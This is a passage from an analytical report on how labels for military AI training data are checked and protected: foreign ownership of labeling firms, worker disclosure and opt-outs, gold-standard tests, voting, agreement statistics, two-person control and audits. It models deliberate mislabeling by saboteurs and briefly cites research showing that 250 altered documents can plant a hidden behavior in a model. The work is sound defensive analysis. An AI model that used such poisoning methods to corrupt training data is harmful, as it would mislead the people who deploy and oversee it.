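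Shared accounts would make a labeler's record unreliable, because one person would be trusted on the basis of another's good scores. They could also undermine redundant labeling if the same person labeled an item through two accounts. In-person work at a secure facility largely prevents account sharing, whatever the labelers' clearance.

Foreign ownership is better documented. Mindrift is a subsidiary of Toloka, which used to belong to the Russian technology company Yandex and is now part of the Dutch group Nebius. GIJN's *Analyzing Job Posting Data to Investigate the African Labor Behind AGI Hype* cites a 2024 finding by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism that Toloka had supplied training data for the Russian government's surveillance technology. A platform with freelancers around the world can therefore serve a hostile state, but the finding does not show that Toloka altered anyone's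 labels, and there is no public evidence that it worked on an American military system.

The owner of a labeling company can do more harm than any single labeler, because the company's managers can write guidelines, assign tasks and change finished labels. The American rules on eCFR partly address this risk. They treat a company as being under foreign influence if a foreign interest could use its power to gain access to classified information or to harm the performance of a classified contract. Deliberately bad labels would seem to count as harming performance. But once officials find that a company is under foreign influence, their primary consideration must be protecting classified information. The test also applies only to companies that have or want a clearance, so it doesn't cover a platform that labels data for commercial models.

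### Should labelers know who the customer is?

Labelers with clearances know they are working for the government. Gig workers often don't, and there are arguments for keeping it that way. If they knew the customer, an instruction to mark one type of ship in one harbor could reveal what an intelligence agency is looking for. Secrecy also makes targeted sabotage harder, since the labelers don't know what the target is. Kauffman, who regrets working on GeoHIVE's border task, accepts that classified work requires some secrecy.

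However, much of the secrecy applies only to the workers. Enabled Intelligence itself announced the Sequoia contract, including the customer, the maximum value and several partners, and a foreign intelligence service can read that press release. Workers can also look into the company themselves, as Kauffman and other GeoHIVE workers began to do after the border task appeared.

Secrecy also has commercial uses. Figure Eight let its customers decide whether to disclose their identities, and a former worker told The Intercept that it named them only in a few situations, typically for academic studies. The researcher Adio Dinika, quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, argues that hiring through intermediaries lets technology companies limit their responsibility for poor treatment of workers. Appen did not explain its secrecy to the Bureau.

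Juliet Schor, a sociologist at Boston College, told The Intercept that workers "absolutely should have the right to know what they are working on", especially when the work is morally or politically controversial. She called this a basic part of democracy. Joan Kinyua, president of the Data Labelers Association, which Kenyan workers founded in 2025, told the Pulitzer Center's reporters that companies should disclose both the customer and the purpose of the work. Otherwise, she said, workers may discover that they have put other people in danger or acted against their own morals or culture, and keep blaming themselves.

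The association also wants to end what 404 Media's *'AI Is African Intelligence'* calls "draconian non-disclosure agreements". Cleared workers also sign non-disclosure agreements, but they know the other party is the US government.

The case for consent is strong because the work can go against a labeler's own interests. GIJN's *Tips to Investigate AI Labor Abuses in the Global South* describes gig workers in East Africa and South Asia who unknowingly helped build AI systems that Russia used to suppress dissent. Labelers also can't refuse work on moral grounds if they don't know what it is for.

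Disclosure might also improve the labels. If the guidelines put ambulances in the class "truck", a labeler who thinks the images are for counting traffic has no reason to object. A labeler who knows the model will help select targets might ask whether the class is too broad. This is plausible, but no public experiment seems to have compared informed and uninformed labelers. Disclosure would also help only if labelers had someone to ask. At Appen, even Will, the manager, could not find out more about a project that made him feel "part of a war somewhere".

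Finally, labelers who learn halfway through a job that the customer is an army may resent it, and they still have access to the data. Kauffman describes "overwhelming regret and sadness". There seems to be no documented case of a labeler taking revenge by deliberately mislabeling data, and Kauffman simply left. Will Pleskow of Figure Eight told The Intercept that he knew of no discontent among the company's workers after Project Maven became public.

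Customers have a reason to fear disclosure anyway, since several Google employees quit in protest over Maven.

### Would an opt-out work?

As a compromise, Kauffman suggests that platforms could add a box for workers who don't want to help build weapons or surveillance systems. Platforms already ask workers about their phones, musical tastes and shopping habits, and use the answers to decide which tasks they see. Kauffman asks why people who can be excluded from a task for not owning an iPhone can't exclude themselves from work they find objectionable.

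Letting workers tick a box to opt out of weapons and surveillance tasks would be easy and would preserve most of the secrecy. Customers would have to tell the platform which tasks were of this kind, but they would not have to give workers their name or describe an operation. Workers who left the box empty would see military and civilian tasks mixed together. The people most likely to resent military work would no longer be doing it, which would be good for them and for security.

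However, an opt-out also changes the mix of opinions among the labelers who remain. Suppose 100 labelers share the checkpoint comparisons equally, and 60 prefer caution. If 20 of those 60 opt out and nobody else does, the rest split 40–40, and the reward gap in favor of caution falls from 0.41 to zero. If 30 opt out, the gap becomes −0.29, and training pushes the model toward force. People who refuse military work may not be unusually cautious about checkpoints, so the real effect could be much smaller. The same problem could affect a cleared workforce, since everyone in it chose to work in defense. The problem matters less for marking trucks, where there is usually a correct answer.

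An opt-out also does little for workers who can't afford to lose the work. Ephantus Kanyugi, a Kenyan worker who has trained recruits for these platforms, told the reporters who investigated Mindrift that workers are made to feel replaceable and are free to leave if they don't like the work. Someone who already waits weeks for a task may not want to turn any down. A platform would at least have to promise not to penalize workers for opting out, and show them how much work they would lose.

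The most serious difficulty is that nobody may know the final use of the data when it is labeled. Appen built a catalog of speech and text data and sold it to various customers, so a recording transcribed for one purpose could later serve another. Preference data for commercial language models has the same problem on a larger scale. A freelancer who ranks a chatbot's answers today can't know whether an army will adopt the model next year. To be sure of avoiding military work, that person would have to refuse all work on general-purpose models, which is much of what platforms like Mindrift offer.

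## How are labels checked today, and how many errors get through?

A clearance is weak evidence that someone's labels are right, so labeling projects also check the labels. They test labelers on items with known answers, have a second person review the work, or have several people label the same item and take a vote. These checks mainly catch carelessness and misunderstanding, and many errors still get through. In one large study of overhead images, a committee changed between 7% and 21% of labels that had already passed a review.

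### The three standard checks

An expert answers a small set of gold-standard items in advance, and software compares the labeler's answers with the expert's. Appen tells customers they can quiz workers on these items before a job and test them on more at intervals during it. According to Appen's *Quality Management*, the platform removes workers whose accuracy falls below a set minimum and leaves their answers out of the results.

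A score based on a few items is unreliable. Suppose the passing score is 70% and each worker has answered ten gold-standard items. A worker who is right 60% of the time still has a 38% chance of passing, while one who is right 80% of the time has a 12% chance of failing. More items would help, but experts have to answer each one. Kovashka and colleagues point out that the items also have to be of the right difficulty. Workers easily spot items that are too easy, and mistakes on very hard ones reveal little about whether a worker is trying.

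*The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* found that workers drawing boxes around objects became less accurate and missed more objects as images required more effort. An image of a port full of vehicles is therefore likely to have worse labels than one of an empty road, even if the same person labels both. Only one of the standard remedies the researchers tried improved the labels. It used gold-standard items that workers could see and gave them regular feedback on their accuracy. Gold-standard items may therefore be more useful for training labelers than for checking their work.

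Review by a second person works well for boxes and outlines, which are slow to draw. Majority voting is the easiest check to set up and the most popular. If three labelers choose between two classes and each gets 10% of items wrong, with unrelated mistakes, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time.

All three checks are best at catching people who are careless or confused. Appen describes its test items as a way to remove "low performing contributors", but a saboteur may perform well on them. Redundant labeling is the most likely of the three to expose a saboteur, but only under conditions that ordinary projects often don't meet.

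### What could xView's checks catch?

The first of xView's three stages of checking was peer review, in which Lam and colleagues had labelers check the class, size and orientation of each other's boxes and look for duplicates. This should catch a car labeled as a truck or a box that is far too big. But a reviewer who concentrates on the boxes may overlook a truck that nobody boxed, and will probably accept any mistake they would have made themselves.

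Besides duplicates and half-finished tiles, the supervisors looked for invalid class names and for boxes that were the wrong shape or outside the image. Software could find most of these faults. A well-drawn box with the wrong class name would pass these checks if the name was valid. The supervisors also used what they found to retrain labelers, which helps with repeated mistakes.

In the last stage, experts labeled six tiles per batch when the data set was 10%, 40%, 70% and 100% complete, so they could catch a widespread problem early. Because the experts made their own labels, this stage could measure how many objects the labelers had missed.

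The experts labeled 24 tiles, about 1.7% of the roughly 1,400 in the data set. At the average density, these contain some 17,000 objects, enough to judge common classes such as buildings and small cars but far too few for rare ones. If a class appears on only 14 of the 1,400 tiles, there is an almost 80% chance that the sample includes none of them. The pass mark (a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.95) also applied to the batch as a whole, so a batch could pass even if every helipad in it was wrong.

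Some of the experts also co-wrote *xView*, and their gold standard would repeat any mistake in the project's class list or guidelines. At least one kind of error, a single box around several buildings, seems to have got through all three stages. Lam and colleagues defend such boxes as typical of real data.

### What does a committee find after a reviewer has finished?

*Looks Can be Deceiving* (Manzini, Perali and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how much a single review misses. It covers 74,128 labels of how badly buildings were damaged, mostly by hurricanes. Armed forces make similar judgments from overhead images after a strike.

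The images came from drones, crewed aircraft and satellites, and 187 annotators labeled them. A single annotator labeled all the buildings on a tile, and a single reviewer then approved, corrected or rejected the tile. Rejected tiles went to a different annotator. Finally, a committee reviewed all the labels and settled the doubtful cases.

| | Drone | Crewed aircraft | Satellite |
|---|---|---|---|
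| Building labels | 20,041 | 20,695 | 33,392 |
| Ground covered by one pixel | About 3 cm | About 15 cm | About 30 cm |
| Initial labels that differed from the committee's | Unknown | 25.27% | 36.95% |
| Labels the committee changed after one review | 6.85% | 14.05% | 20.86% |

The first figure for drones is missing because the labeling software did not keep the initial labels. For the other two sources, a single review removed about 44% of the disagreement with the committee. For satellite images, the committee still changed nearly 7,000 labels that had passed review.

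The reviewers' corrections were mostly good. When a reviewer changed a label, the committee kept the new label 83.0% of the time for crewed aircraft and 77.2% for satellites, and it rarely restored the original. Most of the committee's changes were to labels that the reviewer had left alone. So the reviewers erred mainly by approving too many labels, which is easy to do when an answer is already on the screen.

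Compared with the committee, the initial annotators more often understated damage in images from crewed aircraft and overstated it in satellite images. A model trained on such labels could learn to make the same errors, depending on the source of its training images.

These rates are a poor guide to professional labeling. Of the 187 annotators, 172 were high school students and 7 were in middle school. The other 8 were university students on the research team, who also served as reviewers. Training was a seven-minute lesson and then about 45 minutes of labeling with feedback. Annotators typically spent two seconds or less on each piece of a building. Professionals with more time would presumably make fewer mistakes, leaving fewer for reviewers to miss.

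The committee's answers may also be wrong, because nobody checked them against inspections of the buildings. For crewed aircraft and satellites, the committee also saw both views of a building side by side, so some of its changes to satellite labels may correct errors that no one could have seen in the satellite image alone. Manzini and colleagues add that the three sources covered different disasters and had mostly different annotators, so blurrier images may not be the only reason for the higher rates.

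The study recommends committees over individual review, and more checking of blurry images than of sharp ones. Checking blurry images more is cheap and seems sensible even if the exact rates don't carry over. The case for committees is weaker, because the study used the committee's answers as the standard and so couldn't measure its mistakes.

### Is a vote better than a review?

Blushtein-Livnon, Svoray and Dorman (2024), in *Performance of Human Annotators in Object Detection and Segmentation*, asked 24 students to find and outline small solar panels in aerial images of the Negev desert. Half worked in teams of three whose members labeled separately, and a panel counted if at least two had marked it. In the other teams of three, one student labeled, a second corrected the result and a third corrected it again. The results favored voting. Manzini and colleagues cite the experiment as showing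 that a majority vote beats expert review, but its reviewers were students on the same team, not outside experts.

The researchers compared both groups with a gold standard that four experts had unanimously agreed on. Voting raised precision by 0.03 for finding panels and by 0.12 for outlining them. The researchers suggest that reviewers may hesitate to delete a colleague's marks, or may add doubtful ones to justify their role. With only four teams in each group, the small difference in finding panels could easily be due to chance.

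Voting did not reduce the number of missed panels, which were the more common error throughout, and simple arithmetic shows why. If each of three labelers finds an object with probability q, at least two of them find it with probability

3q² − 2q³

When three labelers decide by majority vote, an easy object that each finds 90% of the time is kept 97% of the time. A well-hidden object that each finds 30% of the time is kept only 22% of the time, which is worse than using a single labeler. At least one of the three finds the hidden object 66% of the time, but most of those sightings are lost in the vote. For a military project where camouflaged vehicles are a concern, it would be better to send every object marked by only one labeler to adjudication, where another person settles the disagreement.

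Six of the students had labeled professionally for an average of 22 months, but they did no better than the others. Counting their votes twice didn't help find panels, and it made the outlines less precise. But six people is a small sample, and solar panels are easy to explain to a beginner, so the result may not hold for telling one missile launcher from another.

### How much agreement is luck?

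Projects without a gold standard often rely on inter-annotator agreement, but a raw percentage can be misleading when one class is common. Suppose two labelers sort 1,000 vehicles, and each calls 100 of them military and 900 civilian. Both labelers call only 50 of the same vehicles military. They agree on 900 vehicles overall, or 90%, but on only half of those each called military.

Two people who handed out the same numbers of labels at random would disagree about 18% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, a common measure of agreement, compares the two rates of disagreement:

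alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Here alpha is 1 − 0.10/0.18, or 0.44. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. *Assessing Data Quality of Annotations With Krippendorff's Alpha* (Nassar, Pavon-Harr and colleagues, 2019) gives 0.67 as the usual benchmark for good agreement and 0.8 for very good.

Four professionals drew boxes around people, vehicles and bicycles. Their agreement scores averaged 0.88 on images from fixed ground cameras but only 0.58 on drone images, which fell short of the benchmark. Groups of ten Mechanical Turk workers labeled a few of the same drone images and scored between 0.09 and 0.37.

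High agreement still doesn't show who is right. Nassar and colleagues trained a detector without the labels of whichever of the four professionals disagreed most with the others. With the number of predicted boxes held roughly equal, it scored an F1 of 0.61, against 0.55 to 0.59 for detectors trained without one of the other three. But the test labels came from those other three, so the test favored the detector trained without the fourth person's labels. When tested against the data set's original labels, the same detector scored the worst of the four, at 0.42 against 0.46 to 0.50. The original labels had problems too, since they counted a bicycle only when somebody was riding it. Neither test shows whether the person who disagreed most was careless or correct.

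### Estimating reliability without known answers

How often labelers agree with one another can show how accurate each of them is, even when nobody knows the right answers. Suppose Ann, Bob and Cal sort the same vehicles into military and civilian. If Ann agrees with each of the others 74% of the time, but Bob and Cal agree with each other only 68% of the time, Ann is probably the most accurate of the three.

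Two labelers agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are p and q and their mistakes are unrelated, the agreement rate is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), which can be rearranged as

2 × agreement − 1 = (2p − 1)(2q − 1)

The left-hand side is 0.48 for each of Ann's pairs and 0.36 for Bob and Cal. Multiplying Ann's two values and dividing by the third gives 0.64, which is the square of 2p − 1 for Ann, so her accuracy is 90%. The same steps give 80% for Bob and Cal. This assumes that all three do better than guessing and that each is equally accurate on both classes.

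The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a more general method in 1979. It starts from provisional answers, such as the majority vote on each item, and compares each labeler's work with them to build a table of that person's mistakes, such as how often they call a military truck civilian. It then recalculates the answers, giving more weight to labelers whose tables show fewer mistakes. It repeats both steps until the results stop changing.

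Suppose Ann, who is right 90% of the time, calls a vehicle military, while Bob and Cal, who are each right 80% of the time, call it civilian. If both classes are equally common, Ann's label alone gives odds of 9 to 1 that the vehicle is military, and Bob's and Cal's each give odds of 4 to 1 that it is civilian. Multiplying these gives odds of 9 to 16, or a 36% chance that the vehicle is military. If Bob and Cal were each right only 70% of the time, that chance would be 62%, and Ann's label would more likely be the correct one.

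The method's main weakness is that it assumes labelers' mistakes are unrelated. If Bob and Cal have both learned to call every green truck military, they will often agree with each other, and the method may well rate Ann as the unreliable one. It also needs several people to label many of the same items, so it doesn't work for projects that pay for only one label per item. Kovashka and colleagues describe later versions that also handle boxes, and one that finds groups of labelers with different skills.

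### Preference data has few right answers

Marking vehicles usually has a correct answer, even if none of the labelers knows it, but there is often no correct way to rank two pieces of advice. The 72.6% agreement among OpenAI's contractors becomes about 0.45 after correcting for chance. That score would be alarming for vehicle labels, but for preferences it may only mean that sensible people differ. In the checkpoint example, honest labelers who split 60–40 agree 52% of the time, so their corrected agreement is close to zero even though none of them is careless.

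Gold-standard items can still catch labelers who click at random if the developer includes pairs in which one answer is plainly worse, for example because it ignores the question. Alonso, Marshall and Najork (2014) tried a related approach for subjective tasks on which workers rarely agree. They added small hidden subtasks, inspired by the puzzles websites use to block bots, to test whether workers were effective. They also split the subjective question into parts that depend less on personal taste. Neither approach would reveal a careful labeler who always favors force in close calls.

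Majority voting on preference labels can do harm because it hides how divided people are. If honest labelers prefer the cautious answer 60% of the time, the majority of a three-person panel will prefer it 65% of the time. Training on these majority votes would raise the best-fitting reward gap between the two answers from 0.41 to 0.61, and larger panels would raise it further. The Dawid–Skene method has the same problem, since it assumes each item has one true answer and treats people who often dissent as unreliable. A developer who wants a model to reflect real disagreement should keep every vote.

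### What is public about Maven and Sequoia?

Very little is public about how anyone checks the labels used in Maven. CrowdFlower offered its customers hidden test items, but it isn't clear whether Google used them in 2017. According to NGA's *Contract Announcements*, the agency gave Scale AI a one-year contract in July 2024 to supply "high-quality data labels" for Maven, but what NGA counted as high quality isn't public. Any quality terms for Sequoia are presumably in the request for proposals on the classified website.

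Enabled Intelligence has described its general approach in a webinar with Kili Technology, which sells the labeling software it uses. Kili's article *Building Reliable Geospatial Training Data for AI* describes the workflow. Several annotators label the same image independently, and software compares their boxes, object counts and classes. Experts settle the disagreements, and someone checks a random sample of the finished labels. The article doesn't say that Sequoia uses this workflow.

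This design is better than a single review because the annotators don't see each other's answers and the experts can spend their time on disputed items. But the experts see only what the software flags. If nine in ten annotators would miss a hidden launcher, two working independently will both miss it 81% of the time. The software then finds no disagreement, and only the random sample might reveal the mistake.

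Enabled Intelligence's published standard is 95% accuracy for training data. Kili Technology's *Enabled Intelligence hits 99% geospatial accuracy* adds that some data sets for testing models require 99%. None of the public accounts explains how the company measures accuracy, including whose answers count as correct and whether a missed object counts as an error.

Even at face value, 95% accuracy allows 50,000 errors in a million labels, and an average can hide poor accuracy in one class. If 100 of 10,000 objects are missile launchers and all 100 are mislabeled, overall accuracy can still be 99%. Seekr's *Explainability Starts at the Label* (2026) warns of this problem in automated labeling, and it applies equally to human labeling.

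Seekr is adding AI agents to Enabled Intelligence's labeling and quality checks. It says the agents will advise, analysts will decide, and the 95% standard will stay. It also expects agencies to spend less on "redundant annotation passes". If that means fewer people label each item independently, the savings would come from the step that produces the disagreements experts examine.

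## Can two independent labelers serve as two-person control?

Two labelers who work separately can provide much of the protection of a two-person rule when an item has a recognizable right answer, such as whether a vehicle is a tank. They provide much less for preference data, because honest people often disagree about which answer is better. They provide almost none against bad guidelines, because both labelers follow the same guidelines.

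### The rule for weapons and codes

Two-person control is a rule that no one may perform a sensitive act alone. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) requires at least two authorized people to be present during any operation with a nuclear weapon, unless a specific safety rule allows an exception. Both people must be able to detect "incorrect or unauthorized procedures" in the task and must understand the safety and security requirements, so a guard who knows nothing about warheads could not serve as one of the two.

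The glossary of the Committee on National Security Systems, which sets security policy for classified government systems, defines two controls with nearly the same test. "Two-person control" covers the communications-security material used to command nuclear forces, and "two-person integrity" covers the storage and handling of cryptographic keys. Both require each person to be able to spot a wrong procedure.

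The Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) required units to mark out "no-lone zones". A violation occurred as soon as a person alone in one had the opportunity to tamper with a weapon, whether or not they did. Team members had to stop and report any wrong act they saw. Two people with only interim certification could not form a team, and whoever controlled entry to the zone could not team up with someone inside.

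The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) also bars people with access to "Sigma 14" information from joining a two-person team that could reach a weapon. This information includes ways to bypass a weapon's safeguards.

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls*, a catalog of safeguards for computer systems, calls the same idea dual authorization. A sensitive command takes effect only after two authorized people approve it. Organizations should also consider rotating the approvers to make collusion harder. For changes to a system, the NIST text reproduced in *CM-5 Access Restrictions for Change* adds that both people need the skill to judge whether the change is correct.

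The catalog also covers separation of duties, which means dividing a process among different people so that no one can abuse it alone. For example, the security staff who control access to a system should not also audit it.

The control lets each organization decide which actions need dual authorization, so an agency could include adding labels to a training set but does not have to.

### What would the rule mean for labels?

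| Question | Weapons and computer systems | Labeling |
|---|---|---|
| Who are the two people? | Two trained, authorized people | Two trained labelers, paired at random |
| What is the act? | Handling a weapon or running a command | Adding a label to the training set |
| How does each detect a wrong act by the other? | By watching, or by examining the request | By labeling the same item without seeing the other's answer |
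| Who may override the rule? | People with authority under rules written in advance | A named official outside the labeling company, with a permanent record |

Two-person control should apply when a label is accepted into the training set, because the label can do no harm before then. Software can hold each label until another person's label matches it. Two people rarely draw exactly the same box, so the project also has to decide what counts as a match, such as the intersection over union (IoU) of 0.5 that xView used. Edits to finished labels need two approvals as well, because otherwise one person could change a label after it had been matched.

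Labelers shouldn't watch each other work the way nuclear teams do. A nuclear technician's partner can check each step against a written procedure, but a labeler who sees a colleague's answer may simply accept it, as the reviewers studied by Manzini and colleagues often did.

Both labelers also have to know the subject. Kovashka and colleagues point out that telling a violin from a viola may take detailed knowledge, and that projects with such fine distinctions have to train and test workers first. Two people who can't tell a missile launcher from a cargo truck may well agree that a launcher is a truck. A labeling project could copy the Air Force's restriction by never pairing two trainees.

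An army will sometimes need labels within hours, for example after an enemy introduces a new decoy. NIST warns about the risks of dual authorization where people must respond immediately. It also describes an "audited override" for cases such as a threat to human life, with conditions set in advance and a record of each use. The Air Force allowed exceptions in emergencies but specified that war plan exercises did not count as emergencies. A labeling project could accept one person's labels on similar terms and have someone else label the same items afterward.

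### How much does a second label help?

Suppose a project has 100,000 items to sort into two classes. Honest labelers are always right, but 2% of labelers are dishonest and always choose the wrong class. With one label per item, 2,000 wrong labels enter the training set.

If two randomly chosen labelers must agree on each item, a wrong label passes only if both are dishonest. The probability of that is 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.0004, which is 40 of the 100,000 items. The probability that exactly one is dishonest is 2 × 0.02 × 0.98, or 0.0392, so 3,920 items go to adjudication. The table shows how the result changes under less favorable assumptions.

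| Case | Items where a dishonest label passes | Items where a dishonest label goes to adjudication | Disagreements between honest labelers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label per item | 2,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Two independent labels | 40 | 3,920 | 0 |
| Two independent labels; honest labelers are wrong 5% of the time | 236 | 3,724 | 9,124 |
| Two independent labels; honest labelers disagree on 25% of items | 614 | 3,346 | 24,010 |
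| Two labels; dishonesty correlated at 0.3 | 628 | 2,744 | 0 |

In the simplest case, the second label cuts the number of bad labels by a factor of 50, and nobody has to identify the saboteurs first. Unlike gold-standard items, this check also works against a saboteur who is nearly always accurate, because an honest partner contradicts each bad label.

Honest mistakes reduce the benefit. If honest labelers are wrong 5% of the time, they will agree with a dishonest partner on 196 of the 3,920 items. That is nearly five times as many bad labels as pairs of saboteurs get through. This is a good reason to keep the nuclear rule's requirement that each person be able to recognize a wrong act.

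Preference data is much harder to protect. OpenAI's contractors disagreed on slightly more than 25% of comparisons. At 25%, honest pairs produce about 24,000 disagreements, making it hard to find the 3,920 items that have one dishonest label. An adjudicator who spent a minute on each disagreement would need more than 450 hours, and a single disagreement would be little evidence of who was dishonest.

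Some of those 3,920 items would never reach the adjudicator because both labelers would give the same wrong answer. If honest labelers each pick the more popular answer about 85% of the time, they disagree with each other 25% of the time. An honest partner would then match a dishonest labeler's less popular answer about 15% of the time, letting roughly 570 more bad labels pass.

The adjudicator would also decide the labels for more than a quarter of the data set. That would give one person far more influence than any labeler had, though the rule is meant to stop one person from acting alone.

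### What if the two labelers are not independent?

The figure of 40 depends on one labeler's dishonesty making the other's no more likely. If p is the share of dishonest labelers and ρ is the correlation between the two people in a pair, the probability that both are dishonest is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

With p at 0.02 and ρ at 0.3, this is 0.00628, so about 630 bad labels pass instead of 40. The result is the same as if 30% of the items went to pairs who were always either both honest or both dishonest, such as one person using two accounts. If one labeler is dishonest, the chance that the other is too rises from 2% to 31%. With a correlation of 1, all 2,000 bad labels pass. The 0.3 is only an illustration, because there seems to be no public estimate of this correlation for labelers.

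Random pairing makes collusion harder, but only in a large team. Forty labelers can form 780 different pairs, so two colluders would share about 128 of the 100,000 items. Five labelers can form only ten pairs, and two colluders among them would share 10,000 items. Rotating the pairs would therefore do little to prevent collusion in a very small cleared team.

Choosing the two labelers from different employers protects against a dishonest manager. Suppose 50 equal-sized companies supply the labelers, and all the dishonest labelers work for one company, whose manager orders the bad labels. If both labelers on each item come from the same company, 2,000 bad labels pass. If they always come from different companies, none pass, and 4,000 items go to adjudication. A military project is more likely to have two suppliers than 50, but if one of the two mislabeled everything, the labelers would disagree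 on nearly every item, which would be hard to miss.

Using labelers from separate employers adds little if one company trains them all and answers their questions. NIST describes using independent software filters to check information that passes between networks with different security rules. Two filters count as independent if they use different underlying code, for example from two vendors. The equivalent for labelers is separate training and supervisors as well as separate employers.

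The adjudicator should work for neither labeling company and should see the two answers without names. Because an adjudicator acts alone on every disputed item, a second adjudicator should also decide a random sample of those items. The Sigma 14 rule suggests that engineers who study how mislabeling could change a model should not label or adjudicate that model's data.

### Two obedient labelers can repeat the same wrong rule

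A common-cause failure is an error that defeats several checks at once because the checks share a source. In labeling, the main shared source is the guidelines. Suppose a bad rule puts ambulances in the class "truck", and ambulances make up 3% of the 100,000 items. Two careful labelers will agree on the wrong class 3,000 times, so none of those items will go to adjudication, and a third labeler would agree with them. In this example, the guidelines cause 75 times as many bad labels as the pairs of saboteurs.

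A supervisor who settles doubtful cases for everyone can have the same effect, as can a blurry image that would make a launcher look like a truck to anyone.

Someone outside the labeling company should therefore approve the guidelines. The Department of Defense requires independent analyses of each nuclear weapon system and its operating procedures. The military services may impose restrictions stricter than those in the approved safety rules, but they may not change the rules on their own. By analogy, an annotation contractor could add examples and explanations to the guidelines, but would need the customer's approval to change what a class means.

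Approval by the customer isn't always enough. Military staff themselves seem to have used a loose definition of an operative for Lavender, the Israeli targeting system. A lawyer or tester who doesn't answer to the program's managers would be better placed to object to such a definition.

Approval also depends on somebody noticing the problem when reading the guidelines. A project could test the guidelines by asking a few experts to label a random sample without seeing them, knowing only what the model is for. If the experts often put ambulances in a separate class, their disagreement with the guidelines would suggest a problem with the rule rather than with any labeler.

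### Can a manager trust a crowd that is mostly dishonest?

Double labeling doesn't work directly for instruction data, because two people who each write a good answer will write different ones. Another person has to judge the answer instead. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) analyzes this arrangement mathematically. Workers produce items, other workers rate them between 0 and 1, and a manager wants to keep the best items. Some raters are reliable, and the others may do anything, including collude with full knowledge of how the reliable ones behave.

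The reliable raters need not be a majority, but their errors must be independent, and they must on average agree when the manager thinks one item is much better than another. The method also assigns items to raters at random. The manager rates a small number of items after everyone else has finished, so dishonest raters cannot react to the manager's ratings.

The method works because reliable raters roughly agree on the ranking and so form a large cluster. If at least a quarter of the raters are reliable, there can be at most four separate clusters of that size, and the manager's own ratings show which one to trust. Because any two raters rarely rate the same item, the algorithm estimates each rater's list of top items under a constraint that favors a small number of shared patterns, rather than comparing raters directly.

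Steinhardt and colleagues also explain why the manager has to rate some items. If most raters are dishonest, they can imitate the reliable ones exactly, except with the items shuffled. Nobody could then distinguish the groups by their ratings alone.

Let α be the share of reliable raters, β the share of items the manager wants to keep, and ε the tolerated loss in average quality. With at least 99% probability, the method selects items whose average quality is within ε of the best possible selection, provided that each rater's number of ratings is at least a constant times

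1 / (βα³ε⁴)

The manager's workload grows roughly with 1/(βε²). Neither workload increases when the numbers of raters and items grow together, even if most raters are hostile. But halving the tolerated loss requires 16 times as many ratings from each rater, and halving the share of reliable raters requires eight times as many. Steinhardt and colleagues say the number of ratings per rater is probably higher than necessary, so the formula is more useful for understanding how the work grows than for planning a budget.

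The guarantee concerns average quality, so targeted harm is still possible. A manager who keeps 50,000 items and tolerates 1% being bad could end up with 500 bad items. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 altered documents to plant a hidden behavior, although they chose those documents themselves. The method also treats the manager's judgment as correct, so, like the median rule of Kleine Buening and colleagues, it does not protect against a bias that everyone shares, including the manager.

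### Which items are worth labeling twice?

Labeling everything twice roughly doubles the labeling cost and adds the cost of adjudicating disagreements. This is particularly expensive for bounding boxes, which are slow to draw. A model could supply the second label more cheaply, if its mistakes differ enough from the labelers'.

Assigning two labelers to each item also takes more cleared labelers, while the clearance rules favor small teams. The Department of Defense similarly tells nuclear units to keep the number of people in an operation to a minimum, but requires at least two.

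A sensible compromise is to have two people label only the items where a mistake could do the most harm, such as missile launchers, armed people and ambulances. Suppose these make up 5% of the 100,000 items. The project labels all 5,000 of them twice, along with a random 10% of the rest, which takes 14,500 extra labels instead of the 100,000 needed to label everything twice. If 2% of labelers are dishonest, the expected number of bad labels among the 5,000 important items falls from 100 to 2.

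About 1,700 bad labels still pass in the other classes, so the compromise makes sense only if those classes are less important. The random sample helps because it can expose a labeler whose colleagues often contradict them.

The project can't rely on the first label to decide which items get a second one. If a labeler calls a launcher a truck, or misses it, a rule to double-check every "launcher" will skip it. It would be safer to choose whole image tiles by location, such as those around military bases, hospitals and checkpoints. The labelers shouldn't know which tiles will get a second label.

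### Are labels the wrong thing to guard?

A critic could argue that the analogy with nuclear weapons fails because a single wrong label almost never matters, whereas a single wrong act with a nuclear weapon can be catastrophic. Nuclear crews also follow written procedures, so a trained partner can recognize a deviation, but nobody can recognize a "wrong" preference between two reasonable answers. The class list and the guidelines also affect a model more than any single labeler does. If so, labeling everything twice costs a lot and protects only the least important decisions in the process.

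The critic is largely right about preference data, where honest disagreements make it impractical to require two labelers to agree. A second vote on some comparisons is still useful as evidence about the labelers. A labeler who favors force more often than their partners over hundreds of comparisons deserves a closer look, even though no single choice was wrong.

The objection is weaker for imagery. An image usually has a right label, and one person may label a large share of the examples in a rare class, so a few people's bad labels could matter. Double labeling also catches ordinary mistakes, which are probably much more common than sabotage, and catching them would justify some of the cost by itself.

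The critic's point about guidelines supports applying two-person control to changing the class list, approving the guidelines, editing finished labels and releasing a batch for training. These acts are rare but have large effects, and a qualified colleague can often recognize a bad decision. A project might need a few dozen such approvals, compared with 100,000 extra labels. These acts resemble work on a nuclear weapon much more closely than drawing a box does, and a military customer should require two people for them first.

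## What can an audit find once the labels are made?

In a label audit, people or software examine finished labels for errors or tampering. An audit can estimate how many labels are wrong and reveal labeling habits that run through a whole data set. It is much worse at finding a few bad labels, and it rarely shows whether a bad label was deliberate. It also depends on records that the annotation contractor has to keep from the first day of labeling.

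### Checking a random sample

The simplest audit is to have experts recheck some of the labels. xBD, a set of satellite images of buildings before and after disasters, is a useful example because people from the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit helped make it. *Creating xBD* (Gupta, Goodman et al., 2019) describes a plan in which experts check a random 4% of the labeling tasks. If they find one wrong task, the whole batch goes back for relabeling.

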